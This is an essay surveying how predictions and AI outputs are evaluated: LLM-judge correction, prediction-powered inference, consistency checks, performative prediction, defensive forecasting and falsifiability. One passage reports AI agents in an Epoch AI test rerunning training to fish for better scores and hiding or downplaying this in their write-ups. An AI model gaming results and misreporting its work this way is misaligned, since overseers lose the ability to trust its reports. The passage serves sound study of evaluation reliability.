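If developers know a judge's error rates, they can correct its scores. Let t be the share of correct answers that it passes and f the share of wrong answers that it passes. A model with true accuracy b then gets a measured score of t·b + f·(1 − b), so:

b = (measured score − f) / (t − f)

In the worked example, t is 1 and f is 0.5, so the corrected accuracy is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5, or 80%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these two rates into its estimates. But the rates must be accurate for the model being tested. If the developer measured f on unrelated models' answers and found 0.25, the corrected accuracy would be about 87%, which is still too high.

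Prediction-powered inference avoids this by measuring the judge's bias on the tested model's own answers. The judge grades a large number of items, N, and people grade a separate random sample of n items, which the judge grades too. The estimate is:

accuracy = (average judge verdict on the N items) + (average of human verdict minus judge verdict on the n items)

Suppose the judge passes 9,000 of 10,000 answers. On another 500, the judge passes 450 and people pass 400. The average difference is (400 − 450)/500, or −10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the pass rate is 90% − 10% = 80%. This estimate is correct on average, however biased the judge is, as long as the human verdicts are correct and the 500 answers are a random sample.

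A good judge also makes the estimate more precise. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, is:

(variance of judge verdicts)/N + (variance of human minus judge)/n

The variance of the combined estimate is 0.09/10,000 + 0.09/500, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points. The 500 human verdicts alone would give 1.8 points. People would have to grade about 850 answers to match the combined estimate without the judge, so the judge's 10,500 verdicts replace about 350 human ones.

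Dorner and colleagues asked how large this saving can ever be. They let developers choose how much weight to give the judge's verdicts, since an uninformative judge would otherwise make the estimate worse. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, then with any number of judge verdicts, no unbiased method can do better than multiplying the number of human labels by:

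1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example, ρ² is 0.44, so the limit is 1.8 and the 500 human verdicts could never be worth more than 900. The main theorem covers a judge that agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the tested model is right. For such a judge, ρ² is at most ½, so the judge can at most double the value of the human labels.

The limit applies even to very accurate judges. Suppose a model gets 1% of questions wrong, and the judge rejects all of those answers along with an equal number of correct ones. The judge is right 99% of the time, but half of its rejections are mistakes, and only people can determine that proportion. The best possible factor is then 1.98.

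In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped slightly. The theorem allows a larger factor when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 20. Under the theorem, a large factor is least likely for the newest models, which are often better than any available judge.

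### Contradictions as evidence of error

A test can detect some errors without labels. If a model gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 60% chance that it will not, the forecasts add up to 120%, so at least one must be too high by 10 percentage points or more. Anyone who bet on both outcomes at prices set by these forecasts would lose money. They would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bill passes and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it fails, spending $1.20 to receive $1 either way.

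Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used such checks in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) on tasks where people can't tell whether a model is right. They found that a strong chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent boards. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse over time, although a record can only improve. In a legal task, a model granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. At least one answer in each pair is wrong, but the contradiction alone isn't enough to identify which.

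Passing consistency checks does not show that a forecaster is accurate. A forecaster that gives 90% to events that happen 10% of the time, and 10% to their opposites, is consistent. So is one that answers 50% to every question and its negation. A consistency check can refute the claim that all of a model's forecasts are right, but it cannot detect errors that are consistent with one another.

Consistency may still be a useful indicator of accuracy in practice. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from a model's forecasts. Across the forecasters tested, this profit correlated with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. Establishing that correlation required real outcomes. The correlation could disappear if developers trained models to be consistent, just as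 agreement between a model's samples stops indicating accuracy once the model is rewarded for it.

The checks also rely on correctly written questions. If a language model writes the negation of "The bill will pass by June" as "The bill will pass after June", forecasts of 40% and 30% do not contradict each other, because the bill might never pass.

### Models' reports on their own results

Researchers have long checked published numbers for consistency. The GRIM test, for example, checks whether a reported average is possible. If 20 people rate something in whole points, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.47 is impossible. Another tool, statcheck, recalculates p-values from the other statistics in a paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that it found at least one inconsistency in about half of the psychology papers examined.

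Papers by AI agents often fail in a way that these checks can't detect. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had people trace 256 numerical claims in 18 papers from *Into the Unknown* back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from the wrong experiment, measurement or run. Simply searching the files for the reported value would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

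One program also compares the words around a number with the labels in the files. It certified 85 claims, and people judged 78 of them to be traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were traceable, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error. A certificate doesn't show that the experiment was sound, either.

A report can also mislead even when every number in it is real. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent their technique. Both struggled, and repeated almost identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points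 above the average, even if the change being tested is useless.

The write-ups also described the new methods at length without making clear that these methods did little or that much of the work already existed. After excluding the gains from repeated runs and adjusting for slower training, Owen and Bye credited Sol with 15% of the improvement the human technique had achieved. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Owen and Bye could establish this because they had the transcripts and a human result for comparison. A reader with only the write-up could fix the number of runs in advance, rerun the finished method several times, and compare the average with the baseline's.

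## Predictions that change the outcomes they predict

Rerunning a method is a fair test because the method's write-up doesn't affect how it performs. But a prediction about people can change its own outcome, because people may act on it. Some predictions are self-defeating, meaning they make their own outcomes less likely. For example, if a navigation app predicts a fast trip along a country road and sends thousands of drivers there after a concert, the road jams and the prediction fails. Other predictions are self-fulfilling. If a bank predicts that a borrower will default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, default becomes more likely.

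Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions can both mislead a tester who compares predictions with outcomes. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that events may confirm a false prediction if it is self-fulfilling and falsify a correct one if it is self-defeating. The philosopher Matthew Kopec argues that such predictions cause serious difficulties for anyone who treats observations as evidence for or against the theory behind the predictions.

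### From Morgenstern to Popper

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any widely accepted forecast will set off reactions that make it fail, so accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible. He illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier station. If Moriarty foresees that, Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. But Holmes is trying to make Moriarty's prediction fail, whereas most people who react to an economic forecast have no such aim.

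The sociologist Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described predictions that bring about the outcome they predict. In his parable, a false rumour spreads in 1932 that a sound bank is insolvent. Enough depositors believe it and withdraw their money to make the bank fail. Merton notes that the people who spread such a rumour will cite the failure as proof that they were right. The failure confirms that the bank would fail, but not that it was insolvent before the rumour. Merton thought this problem was unique to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He mentioned self-defeating predictions only in a footnote, as "suicidal" prophecies.

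Merton's main example was racial discrimination. White trade unionists excluded Black workers because they believed Black workers were strikebreakers. Exclusion from unions and from many jobs left thousands of Black workers with little choice but to accept work from employers whose staff were on strike, and the unionists took this as evidence for their belief. The records of these unions could not show whether strikebreaking had led to the exclusion or resulted from it. Merton found a test in the industries where unions had stopped acting on the belief and begun to admit Black workers. Strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared there, which was evidence against the belief.

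Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek myth, an oracle's prophecy leads Oedipus to kill his father. The effect was awkward for Popper because he believed that the natural and social sciences share a method. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never resolved the inconsistency. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), later writers rediscovered Merton's idea under several more names, including "bootstrapped induction".

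### Public forecasts that come true

In separate 1954 papers, Grunberg and Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered Morgenstern by asking whether a forecaster can allow for the public's reaction in advance. Grunberg and Modigliani considered market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Simon considered election polls. Palacio-Vera writes the problem as p = R(P), where P is the public forecast, p is the outcome, and the function R describes how the outcome depends on the forecast. A forecast is correct if R(P) = P.

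Suppose people avoid crowded concerts, so that if the organisers forecast that a share P of the hall will be filled, the actual share is 0.8 − 0.6P. If they announce 80%, the hall will be 32% full. If they announce 32%, it will be about 61% full. But if they announce 50%, it will be 50% full, so a correct public forecast exists even though people react against it.

If the outcome changes continuously with the published forecast, at least one forecast will come true. On a graph of the outcome against forecasts from 0% to 100%, the curve starts at or above the diagonal line where the two are equal and ends at or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere. Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a more general result that also covers forecasts of several quantities at once. The argument fails if the reaction jumps. For example, if everyone attends an event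 when the forecast turnout is below 50% and nobody attends when it is 50% or more, every forecast is wrong.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera stresses that finding it requires knowing R, including how much people will believe the announcement. If the forecast has only half as much influence, so that attendance is 0.8 − 0.3P, the correct announcement is about 62% instead of 50%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. The 1954 papers therefore refuted the claim that correct public forecasts are impossible in principle, but gave no practical way to make them.

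### Performative prediction

A machine learning developer can deploy a model, collect the resulting data and train again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a mathematical theory of this process. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that does something instead of describing it, such as "I apologise". Sociologists had already applied the idea to finance. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, cite research on the Black–Scholes–Merton model for pricing options, which "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved.

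The theory's central concept is the distribution map D, which gives the population of data D(θ) that would result from deploying a model θ. The map can include changes in outcomes, such as defaults caused by high interest rates, and changes in inputs. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. The purchase changes the prediction, whether or not it helps the student.

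The performative risk of a model is its average loss (for example, the squared difference between prediction and outcome) on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average loss of θ on D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the models the developer could deploy. Retraining does something different. It finds the model with the lowest average loss on the data from the current model's deployment:

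next model = the model with the lowest average loss on D(current model)

If this returns the current model, the model is performatively stable, and further retraining on the same kind of data won't change it.

### A better model that looks worse

A stable model need not be optimal. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same example, with the same numbers, could describe a school that forecasts which pupils will pass an exam. Half the pupils did well last year and half did badly. If the school forecast 50% for everyone, 70% of the stronger group and 30% of the weaker group would pass. Forecasts above 50% encourage pupils and forecasts below 50% discourage them, raising or lowering the pass rate by a quarter of the forecast's distance from 50%. The school considers only models whose forecasts for the two groups are equally far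 from 50%, above it for the stronger group and below it for the weaker group.

Retraining leads to forecasts of 76.7% and 23.3%, which match the resulting pass rates. However, forecasts of 90% and 10% have a lower performative risk:

| Model | Forecasts | Pass rates after its own deployment | Squared error on its own data | Squared error on the stable model's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 76.7% and 23.3% | 76.7% and 23.3% | 0.179 | 0.179 |
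| Optimal | 90% and 10% | 80% and 20% | 0.170 | 0.197 |

If a school deploys the stable model and tests both models on the resulting records, the optimal model will have the higher error, 0.197 against 0.179. More records would only make the school more confident in this ranking. Deploying the optimal model would not change the ranking either, since on the resulting data the optimal model would have an error of 0.170 and the stable model 0.161. The optimal model has the lower error only if the school tests each model on data from that model's own deployment, where the optimal model's error is 0.170 and the stable model's is 0.179.

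The optimal model's forecasts are exaggerated by 10 points for each group, so it is less calibrated than the stable model. But its extreme forecasts also push the pass rates further apart, which makes the results easier to predict. This lowers the error by more than the exaggeration raises it, so the optimal model has a lower error than the stable one. It also causes more of the weaker pupils to fail, so a school might have good reason to reject it.

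Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, describes a stable model as one whose optimality cannot be refuted with the data it induces. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that developers can establish that a model is stable using only the data from its own deployment, but to establish that it is optimal, they have to know how every alternative would perform on the data from that alternative's deployment.

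Stable forecasts can be far from optimal. In an example from Perdomo, an event is 1 percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and 1 point less likely if the forecast is higher. No single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a number very slightly above it is right on average, and has almost no reason to change based on the data. The squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecaster who always forecasts 0% has an error of only 0.01, because the event then happens 1% of the time. Perdomo also proves that developers can efficiently find forecasts that remain calibrated after deployment, but this example shows that such forecasts may be useless.

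### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how much the data can change when the model changes by one unit. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply as the model moves away from the best one for the current data, so a change in the data moves the best model less. A high β means that the slope of the loss can change quickly when the data or the model changes. Each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of its previous value. In the exam example, the distance falls to a quarter each round, so a few rounds bring the model close to the stable one.

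The condition is tight, in that retraining can fail to converge if any assumption is dropped. The concert hall with a sudden reaction has no stable forecast. If the organisers forecast an empty hall, everyone comes. They retrain and forecast a full hall, so nobody comes, and the forecasts alternate between 0% and 100% forever. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 50%, although it leaves the hall empty and is therefore off by 50 percentage points. The deployment data refute every forecast here, whereas the school's data can't reveal the better model.

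Weak feedback also limits how far a stable model can be from an optimal one. Under assumptions similar to those above, Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between them is at most proportional to ε/γ. This bound is loose when feedback is strong, so Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, look for the optimal model directly. They identify conditions under which the performative risk is convex, which means that a search cannot get stuck at a model that is better than similar models but not the best overall. But a developer can measure the performative risk of a new model only by deploying it or by knowing how people would respond.

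### A model that is accurate about its own influence

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, examines what retraining learns when the model's influence is strong. One example is a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. Part of the watch time depends on something the prediction does not affect, such as the video's quality, which Hardt calls the stable signal. The rest is proportional to the prediction:

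average outcome = a·s + b·(prediction)

In this formula, s is the stable signal, a is its strength and b is the strength of the feedback. Suppose that for one video a·s is 0.2 hours and b is 0.5, and the platform starts with a prediction of 0. Visitors watch for 0.2 hours on average, so the retrained model predicts 0.2. The platform then displays the video more prominently, and visitors watch for 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 hours. The next two predictions are 0.3 and 0.35, and later ones approach 0.4.

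When it predicts 0.4 hours, the model is accurate on average, but it causes half of that watch time itself. Whether this is an error depends on what the platform claims. If the platform claims that visitors will watch for 0.4 hours while it uses this model, a held-out sample of current visits will support the claim. If it treats 0.4 hours as the watch time that the video's quality alone would produce, perhaps to decide how much to pay the video's maker, the figure is twice the correct value. The held-out sample can't reveal this error, because the average would also be 0.4 if a·s were 0.4 and there were no feedback, or if a·s were 0.1 and b were 0.75.

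In the limiting case, where a is 0 and b is 1, the average outcome equals the prediction, whatever the prediction is. Visitors watch for an average of 0.4 hours if the model predicts 0.4, and 0.7 hours if it predicts 0.7. Retraining therefore changes nothing, and no data from a model's own deployment can refute its predictions. Comparing deployments of two models with different predictions would reveal the problem, because the average outcome would change to match each model's prediction.

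Hardt shows that a language model trained only on its own text would stay exactly as it was if it had unlimited data. With finite datasets, it is subject to model collapse. Human text provides a stable signal, so if it makes up 10% of each new training set, the difference between the model and human text shrinks by a tenth per round.

Even a small stable signal changes the limiting case. If b is 1 and a·s is 0.2, the predictions rise from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and keep growing. Each is 0.2 hours too low, so the deployment data refute all of them.

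### Recovering the feedback from two retraining steps

The predictions made on the way to 0.4 contain information that is missing once the model has settled. Hardt shows that three successive predictions are enough to calculate b, because feedback makes each change b times as large as the one before. With the predictions 0, 0.2 and 0.3:

b = (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.2 − 0) = 0.5

a·s = 0.2 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.2

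stable prediction = 0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

The platform could stop after these two steps and move directly to 0.4. It would also know that the video would attract only 0.2 hours of viewing if the prediction were 0.

The calculation works only while the model's predictions are still changing. Once they have settled at 0.4, both changes are zero and their ratio is undefined. The calculation also assumes exact averages, and measurement error matters more as the changes get smaller. If the last three predictions were 0.39, 0.395 and 0.3975, an error of up to 0.002 in the last one could make the estimate of b anything from 0.1 to 0.9.

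Drift in the environment is a more serious problem. Suppose the predictions have no effect, but the video is becoming more popular for other reasons. Visitors watch for 0.2 hours in the first round, 0.3 in the second and 0.35 in the third. The model's predictions are again 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35. The formula gives b = 0.5, although the true value is 0.

If feedback and quality are constant, the first three predictions imply that the fourth will be 0.35. Any other figure would refute that assumption, but 0.35 would not prove it, because drift can produce the same sequence. Hardt notes that when the environment changes, a single history of retraining no longer identifies b without further assumptions about the change. To separate the two explanations, the platform would need to vary its predictions experimentally.

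### Regularisation against strong feedback

Retraining in Hardt's basic model converges only if b is between −1 and 1. If a·s is 0.2 and b is 1.5, the predictions grow from 0 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.95, and then faster and faster. If b is −1 instead, they alternate between 0 and 0.2.

Hardt's remedy is regularisation, which means adding a penalty for large values to the loss. Developers normally use it to stop a model from fitting noise in the training data. Here its purpose is to limit the model's influence on later data. If the penalty is c times the square of the prediction, the update becomes:

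next prediction = (a·s + b·current prediction) / (1 + c)

The prediction converges to a·s/(1 + c − b) whenever b is between −(1 + c) and 1 + c, so a large enough penalty can make it converge for feedback of any strength.

The resulting predictions are inaccurate. With b at 1.5 and c at 1, the prediction settles at 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 hours. The average watch time is then 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 hours, twice the prediction. Retraining no longer changes the model, but its own data refute the claim that it predicts watch time accurately. If b is the same for every video, however, all the predictions are proportional to the stable signal, so the model ranks the videos correctly. Retraining "seeks" stable signals in this sense.

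Hardt illustrates the result with a platform where clicks depend 90% on the model's display ranking and 10% on item quality. Retraining still settles on quality eventually, but each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 22 rounds to reduce the error to a tenth of its original size.

The ranking can be wrong if feedback differs between items. Suppose video A has a stable part of 0.3 hours and a b of 0.2, while video B has a stable part of 0.2 hours and a b of 0.6. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 0.375 for A and 0.5 for B, so the platform ranks B first even though A is better. With a penalty of c = 1, they settle at about 0.167 for A and 0.143 for B, which is the right order. But a platform that doesn't know how b varies between videos can't tell from the final predictions which penalty is large enough.

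Perdomo and colleagues require feedback to be weak, whereas Hardt allows strong feedback but assumes it has a particular form. Hardt's main results require the best prediction for the new data to be a linear function of the deployed prediction. Hardt shows that this can hold even when people's responses are not linear, if the loss matches the form of the response. The theory does not cover sudden reactions like the one in the concert hall.

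### Equilibrium or continuing scrutiny

De Unánue and Sobrino question whether developers should look for an equilibrium at all. Their paper presents thirteen theses on machine learning in public institutions, based on fifteen years of applied work in government. They argue that performativity is the normal condition of applied machine learning, and that institutions should respond by staying continuously engaged with what their models do. When a prosecutor's office uses a model to prioritise cases, for example, the scores influence which witnesses the staff interview and which evidence they analyse. This changes which cases are viable, and the next model trains on the results.

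They propose to judge a model by its "performative validity", meaning whether deploying it has the effects the institution intends, compared with what the institution did before. Predictive accuracy can be a poor guide to this. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them. Suppose a model gives each of 100 students a 40% chance of graduating, the school tutors them, and 70 graduate. The forecasts look badly calibrated, but that may be because the tutoring worked. The model may also have been too pessimistic from the start, and we can't tell from the graduation figures alone which explanation is right.

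The criticism is strongest on change over time. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution of data, which is unlikely in a prosecutor's office whose staff, laws and caseload change. Hardt partly relaxes this assumption. If the penalty keeps feedback under control in every round, the effect of the starting model fades even if the environment keeps changing. But there may then be no single stable model, so a developer who stops monitoring once the predictions seem to have converged could miss a later change.

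Continuing scrutiny is also difficult, because once an institution has deployed a model, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. De Unánue and Sobrino acknowledge this, so they want the institution to document its previous practice as a baseline. The baseline makes the claim of improvement more precise, but when the institution compares its results with earlier years, drift can still be mistaken for the model's effect, as it can in the two-step calculation. If convictions rise after the prosecutor's office adopts the model, better policing could be the cause. The office could rule this out only if it kept handling some comparable cases the old way.

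## Passing calibration tests without knowledge of the process

A forecaster with no such comparison can offer only a record of predictions and outcomes. By adjusting to its own past errors, a forecaster can achieve some kinds of good record on any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chooses. A good record of this kind therefore doesn't by itself show that the forecaster knows anything about the process behind the outcomes, such as the weather.

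### A rule that repeats the last outcome

Suppose a forecaster predicts each day whether it will rain, with 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. The rule is to subtract the sum of past predictions from the sum of past outcomes, and to predict 1 if the difference is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. On the outcomes 1, 0, 1, 1, it works like this:

| Day | Difference before the day | Prediction | Outcome |
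|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Predictions and outcomes both average 75%, although half the predictions are wrong. After the first day, the rule predicts the previous day's outcome. The total of the predictions minus the total of the outcomes is therefore always 0 or −1, and after T days the two averages differ by at most 1/T. If rainy and dry days alternate, every prediction after the first is wrong, but the averages still differ by at most 1/T.

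Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, use a similar rule to introduce a family of methods that derive predictions from past mistakes instead of assumptions about the future. Let S be the difference so far, p the next prediction and y the next outcome. The square of the new difference is:

(S + y − p)² = S² + 2S(y − p) + (y − p)²

If S is zero or more, we predict 1, so y − p can't be positive, and if S is negative, we predict 0, so y − p can't be negative. The middle term is therefore never above zero, so S² grows by at most 1 a day and the averages differ by at most 1/√T. This limit is looser than 1/T, but the same argument works for much stricter tests and requires no assumption about where the outcomes come from.

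Some tests are so weak that a forecaster can pass them without looking at the outcomes. Suppose a weather service promises that the temperature will stay below its published limit on 90% of days. It could publish a limit of 1,000 °C whenever the share of successes so far is 90% or less, and −1,000 °C otherwise. The share would approach 90% without the service measuring any temperatures. Perdomo and Recht generalize this trick to any percentage.

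### Calibration on any sequence

The rule that repeats the last outcome would fail a calibration test. If rainy and dry days alternate, it rains every time the rule gives a 0% chance of rain, but only the first time it gives a 100% chance.

No forecaster who follows a fixed rule can be calibrated on every sequence. An opponent who knows the rule can make it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. But Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) proves that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run whatever the outcomes. This holds even against an opponent who knows the method, provided the opponent chooses each outcome before seeing the latest random draw.

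One way to do it is to forecast only multiples of 10%. For each of these values, the forecaster looks at the days that got that forecast and records the excess, which is the number of rainy days minus the number the forecasts implied. The next forecast then follows from the excesses:

1. If the excess at 0% is zero, forecast 0%. If the excess at 100% is zero, forecast 100%.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring values where the lower has a positive excess and the higher has a zero or negative one.
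3. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average excess zero.

Suppose the excess is 3 at 40% and −1 at 50%. The forecaster chooses 40% with probability ¼ and 50% with probability ¾, which makes the average excess ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0. The middle term of the formula, 2S(y − p), then averages 0.15 whether it rains or not, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one outcome over the other. A finer grid makes this term smaller. Over time, the calibration error falls until it is no larger than the spacing of the grid. Perdomo and Recht trace the use of two neighbouring values to *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (1999), by Dean Foster.

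### K29

In 2005, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, described a method that needs no randomness, called K29 because it adapts a proof that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1929. The method adds up past errors and gives more weight to those from forecasts close to the one under consideration:

S(p) = sum over past days of K(p, pᵢ)·(yᵢ − pᵢ)

The weight K(p, pᵢ) is largest when p equals the past forecast pᵢ and falls smoothly as they move apart. K29 chooses the next forecast in three steps:

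1. If S(1) is zero or more, forecast 1.
2. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or less, forecast 0.
3. Otherwise, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it crosses zero somewhere between them. Find that point by repeatedly halving the interval, and forecast it.

Suppose it rained after a forecast of 30%, an error of +0.7, and stayed dry after a forecast of 60%, an error of −0.6. Suppose also that each error's weight falls linearly from 1, if its forecast equals the next one, to 0, if the two differ by 50 percentage points. The next forecast is then about 48%, because the first error has a weight of about 0.65 and the second about 0.75, so the weighted errors cancel.

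Vovk and colleagues interpret this as a betting game in which a sceptic bets at the odds the forecasts imply. If the forecasts are right, the chance that the sceptic ever turns $1 into $20 is at most one in 20, so doing so refutes the forecasts at the usual 5% level. Suppose the sceptic must reveal in advance how each day's stake depends on the forecast, and the stake changes continuously with the forecast. The forecaster can then always choose a forecast at which the sceptic can't make money, usually the one where the stake is zero. So for every continuous test of this kind, there is a way of forecasting that passes it.

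Vovk and colleagues tested K29 on 1,000 random outcomes with even odds, then 1,000 zeros, then 1,000 ones. At first, its forecasts were almost identical to those of a standard rule based on the share of ones so far. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began, and rose again when the ones began, but paused around 50%.

K29 is consistent with the result that fixed rules can fail. Against the opponent who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, K29's forecasts approach 50%. It rains after every forecast of 49.99% and never after one of 50.01%, so a test that splits the record at exactly 50% would refute the forecasts. A continuous test has to treat the two values almost alike, so the forecasts pass it. An observer who sees only rounded forecasts would also miss the problem.

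Calibration is therefore poor evidence of knowledge. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) recommends testing forecasters by their Brier score instead, which is the sum of the calibration error and a refinement score. The refinement score is lower when the forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones. In the paper's example, rainy and dry days alternate. A forecaster who says 100% on every rainy day and 0% on every dry day is calibrated, and so is one who always says 50%, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25.

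### Indistinguishable from the truth

Computer scientists have generalised calibration to other tests. Suppose a school with equal numbers of girls and boys forecasts a 70% chance of passing an exam for every pupil, and 90% of the girls and 50% of the boys pass. The forecasts are calibrated overall but miscalibrated for both groups. Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list.

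Outcome indistinguishability starts from a list of tests instead of a list of groups. Each test looks at a person's features x, the prediction p and the outcome y, and gives a verdict. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable if every test on the list gives nearly the same average verdict on the real outcomes as on simulated ones drawn from the predicted probabilities. For yes-or-no outcomes, each test reduces to a function c(x, p), and the predictor passes if

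|average of c(x, p)·(y − p)| ≤ ε

For the school, a test with c = 1 for girls and c = 0 for boys gives ½ × 0.2 = 0.1, so the predictor fails if ε is less than 0.1. The property always depends on the list of tests, so a predictor that passes 100 tests might fail the 101st.

Perdomo asks whether a predictor can have this property when its predictions influence the outcomes. The 1954 papers had proved that correct public forecasts can exist, but not how to find them. Perdomo shows that defensive forecasting can find such a predictor efficiently:

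1. Run a method such as K29 on n people, one at a time. Each person's outcome may depend on the forecast they received.
2. Keep the n prediction rules that the method used along the way.
3. For each new person, pick one of these rules at random and use its prediction.

This works because K29's guarantee holds for any sequence, including one in which the outcomes react to the forecasts. If the list has k tests that are continuous in p, with values of c between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average for every test is at most:

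√(k/n) + 4·√((ln k + ln(1/δ))/n)

With 100 tests, a million people and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.02. With 10,000 people it is about 0.21, which is too loose to be of much use.

The theorem allows the reaction to a forecast to be sudden, unlike earlier proofs that retraining converges. For instance, a school may give extra help to every pupil whose forecast is below a threshold. But Perdomo assumes that the way people react stays the same and that forecasts affect only outcomes, not features, so the theorem would not cover a family that buys books to improve a child's forecast.

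Perdomo also proves that if the list includes suitable tests, the resulting predictor is performatively stable. When outcomes look as if they came from the predicted probabilities, no alternative predictor covered by the tests can have a noticeably lower squared error on them, because the true probabilities minimise the expected squared error. But this comparison uses only data that the predictor itself produced.

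### Calibrated forecasts with the largest possible error

Perdomo's event that no single forecast gets exactly right shows how little these guarantees can mean. Its chance is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 otherwise. The forecaster chooses with equal probability between 0.5 and 0.5 + α, where α is tiny. After a forecast of 0.5 the event happens 51% of the time, so y − p averages +0.01. After the other forecast it averages −0.01. The result for any test c is therefore:

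½ × 0.01 × c(0.5) − ½ × 0.01 × c(0.5 + α)

If c is continuous, its two values get closer together as α shrinks, and the result approaches zero. The forecasts pass every such test to within any desired tolerance, even though their squared error is the worst possible.

A test that can tell the two forecasts apart would catch the problem. If c is 1 at exactly 0.5 and 0 everywhere else, the test's value is 0.005, however small α is. Perdomo's paper states its result for all bounded tests in the introduction but proves it only for those that are continuous in p. In practice, the discontinuous test would need thousands of full-precision forecasts to detect a gap of only one percentage point.

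Even this test would not identify a better forecast. Always forecasting 0% or always 100% leaves the same one-point gap between forecast and frequency, although it reduces the squared error from about 0.25 to 0.01.

### Falsifiable theories from an expert who knows nothing

Popper's criterion seems stricter, because a falsifiable theory has to rule something out. Olszewski and Sandroni (2011), in *Falsifiability*, examine whether this criterion can expose an expert who knows nothing. In their model, a tester called Alice wants to learn the probabilities of future events, and Bob claims to know them. Bob has to provide a complete theory in advance, giving the probability of the next outcome after every possible history. Alice pays him if the theory is falsifiable, meaning that after any history it rules out some further sequence of outcomes. If such a sequence occurs, Bob pays a fine.

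In a simple case, Alice draws one ball from an urn with ten possible colours. Bob is paid $10 to name a colour she won't draw, and is fined $100 if he is wrong. If he knows the contents of the urn, he names the rarest colour. Its chance is at most 10%, so his expected fine is at most $10 and he can accept the contract whatever the urn contains. If he knows nothing, he can name a colour at random. His chance of being wrong is exactly 10% for every possible urn, so he can still accept.

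More data do not help Alice. Suppose the outcomes are rain or no rain. Bob can choose a random sequence of ten outcomes and declare it impossible for the first ten days. He does the same with a random sequence of 11 outcomes for the next 11 days, 12 for the 12 days after that, and so on forever. His theory is falsifiable at every point. The chance that the weather ever matches one of his sequences is at most:

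1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + 1/4,096 + … = 1/512

This is about 0.2%, whatever the weather does. If Alice raises the fine, Bob can start with longer sequences.

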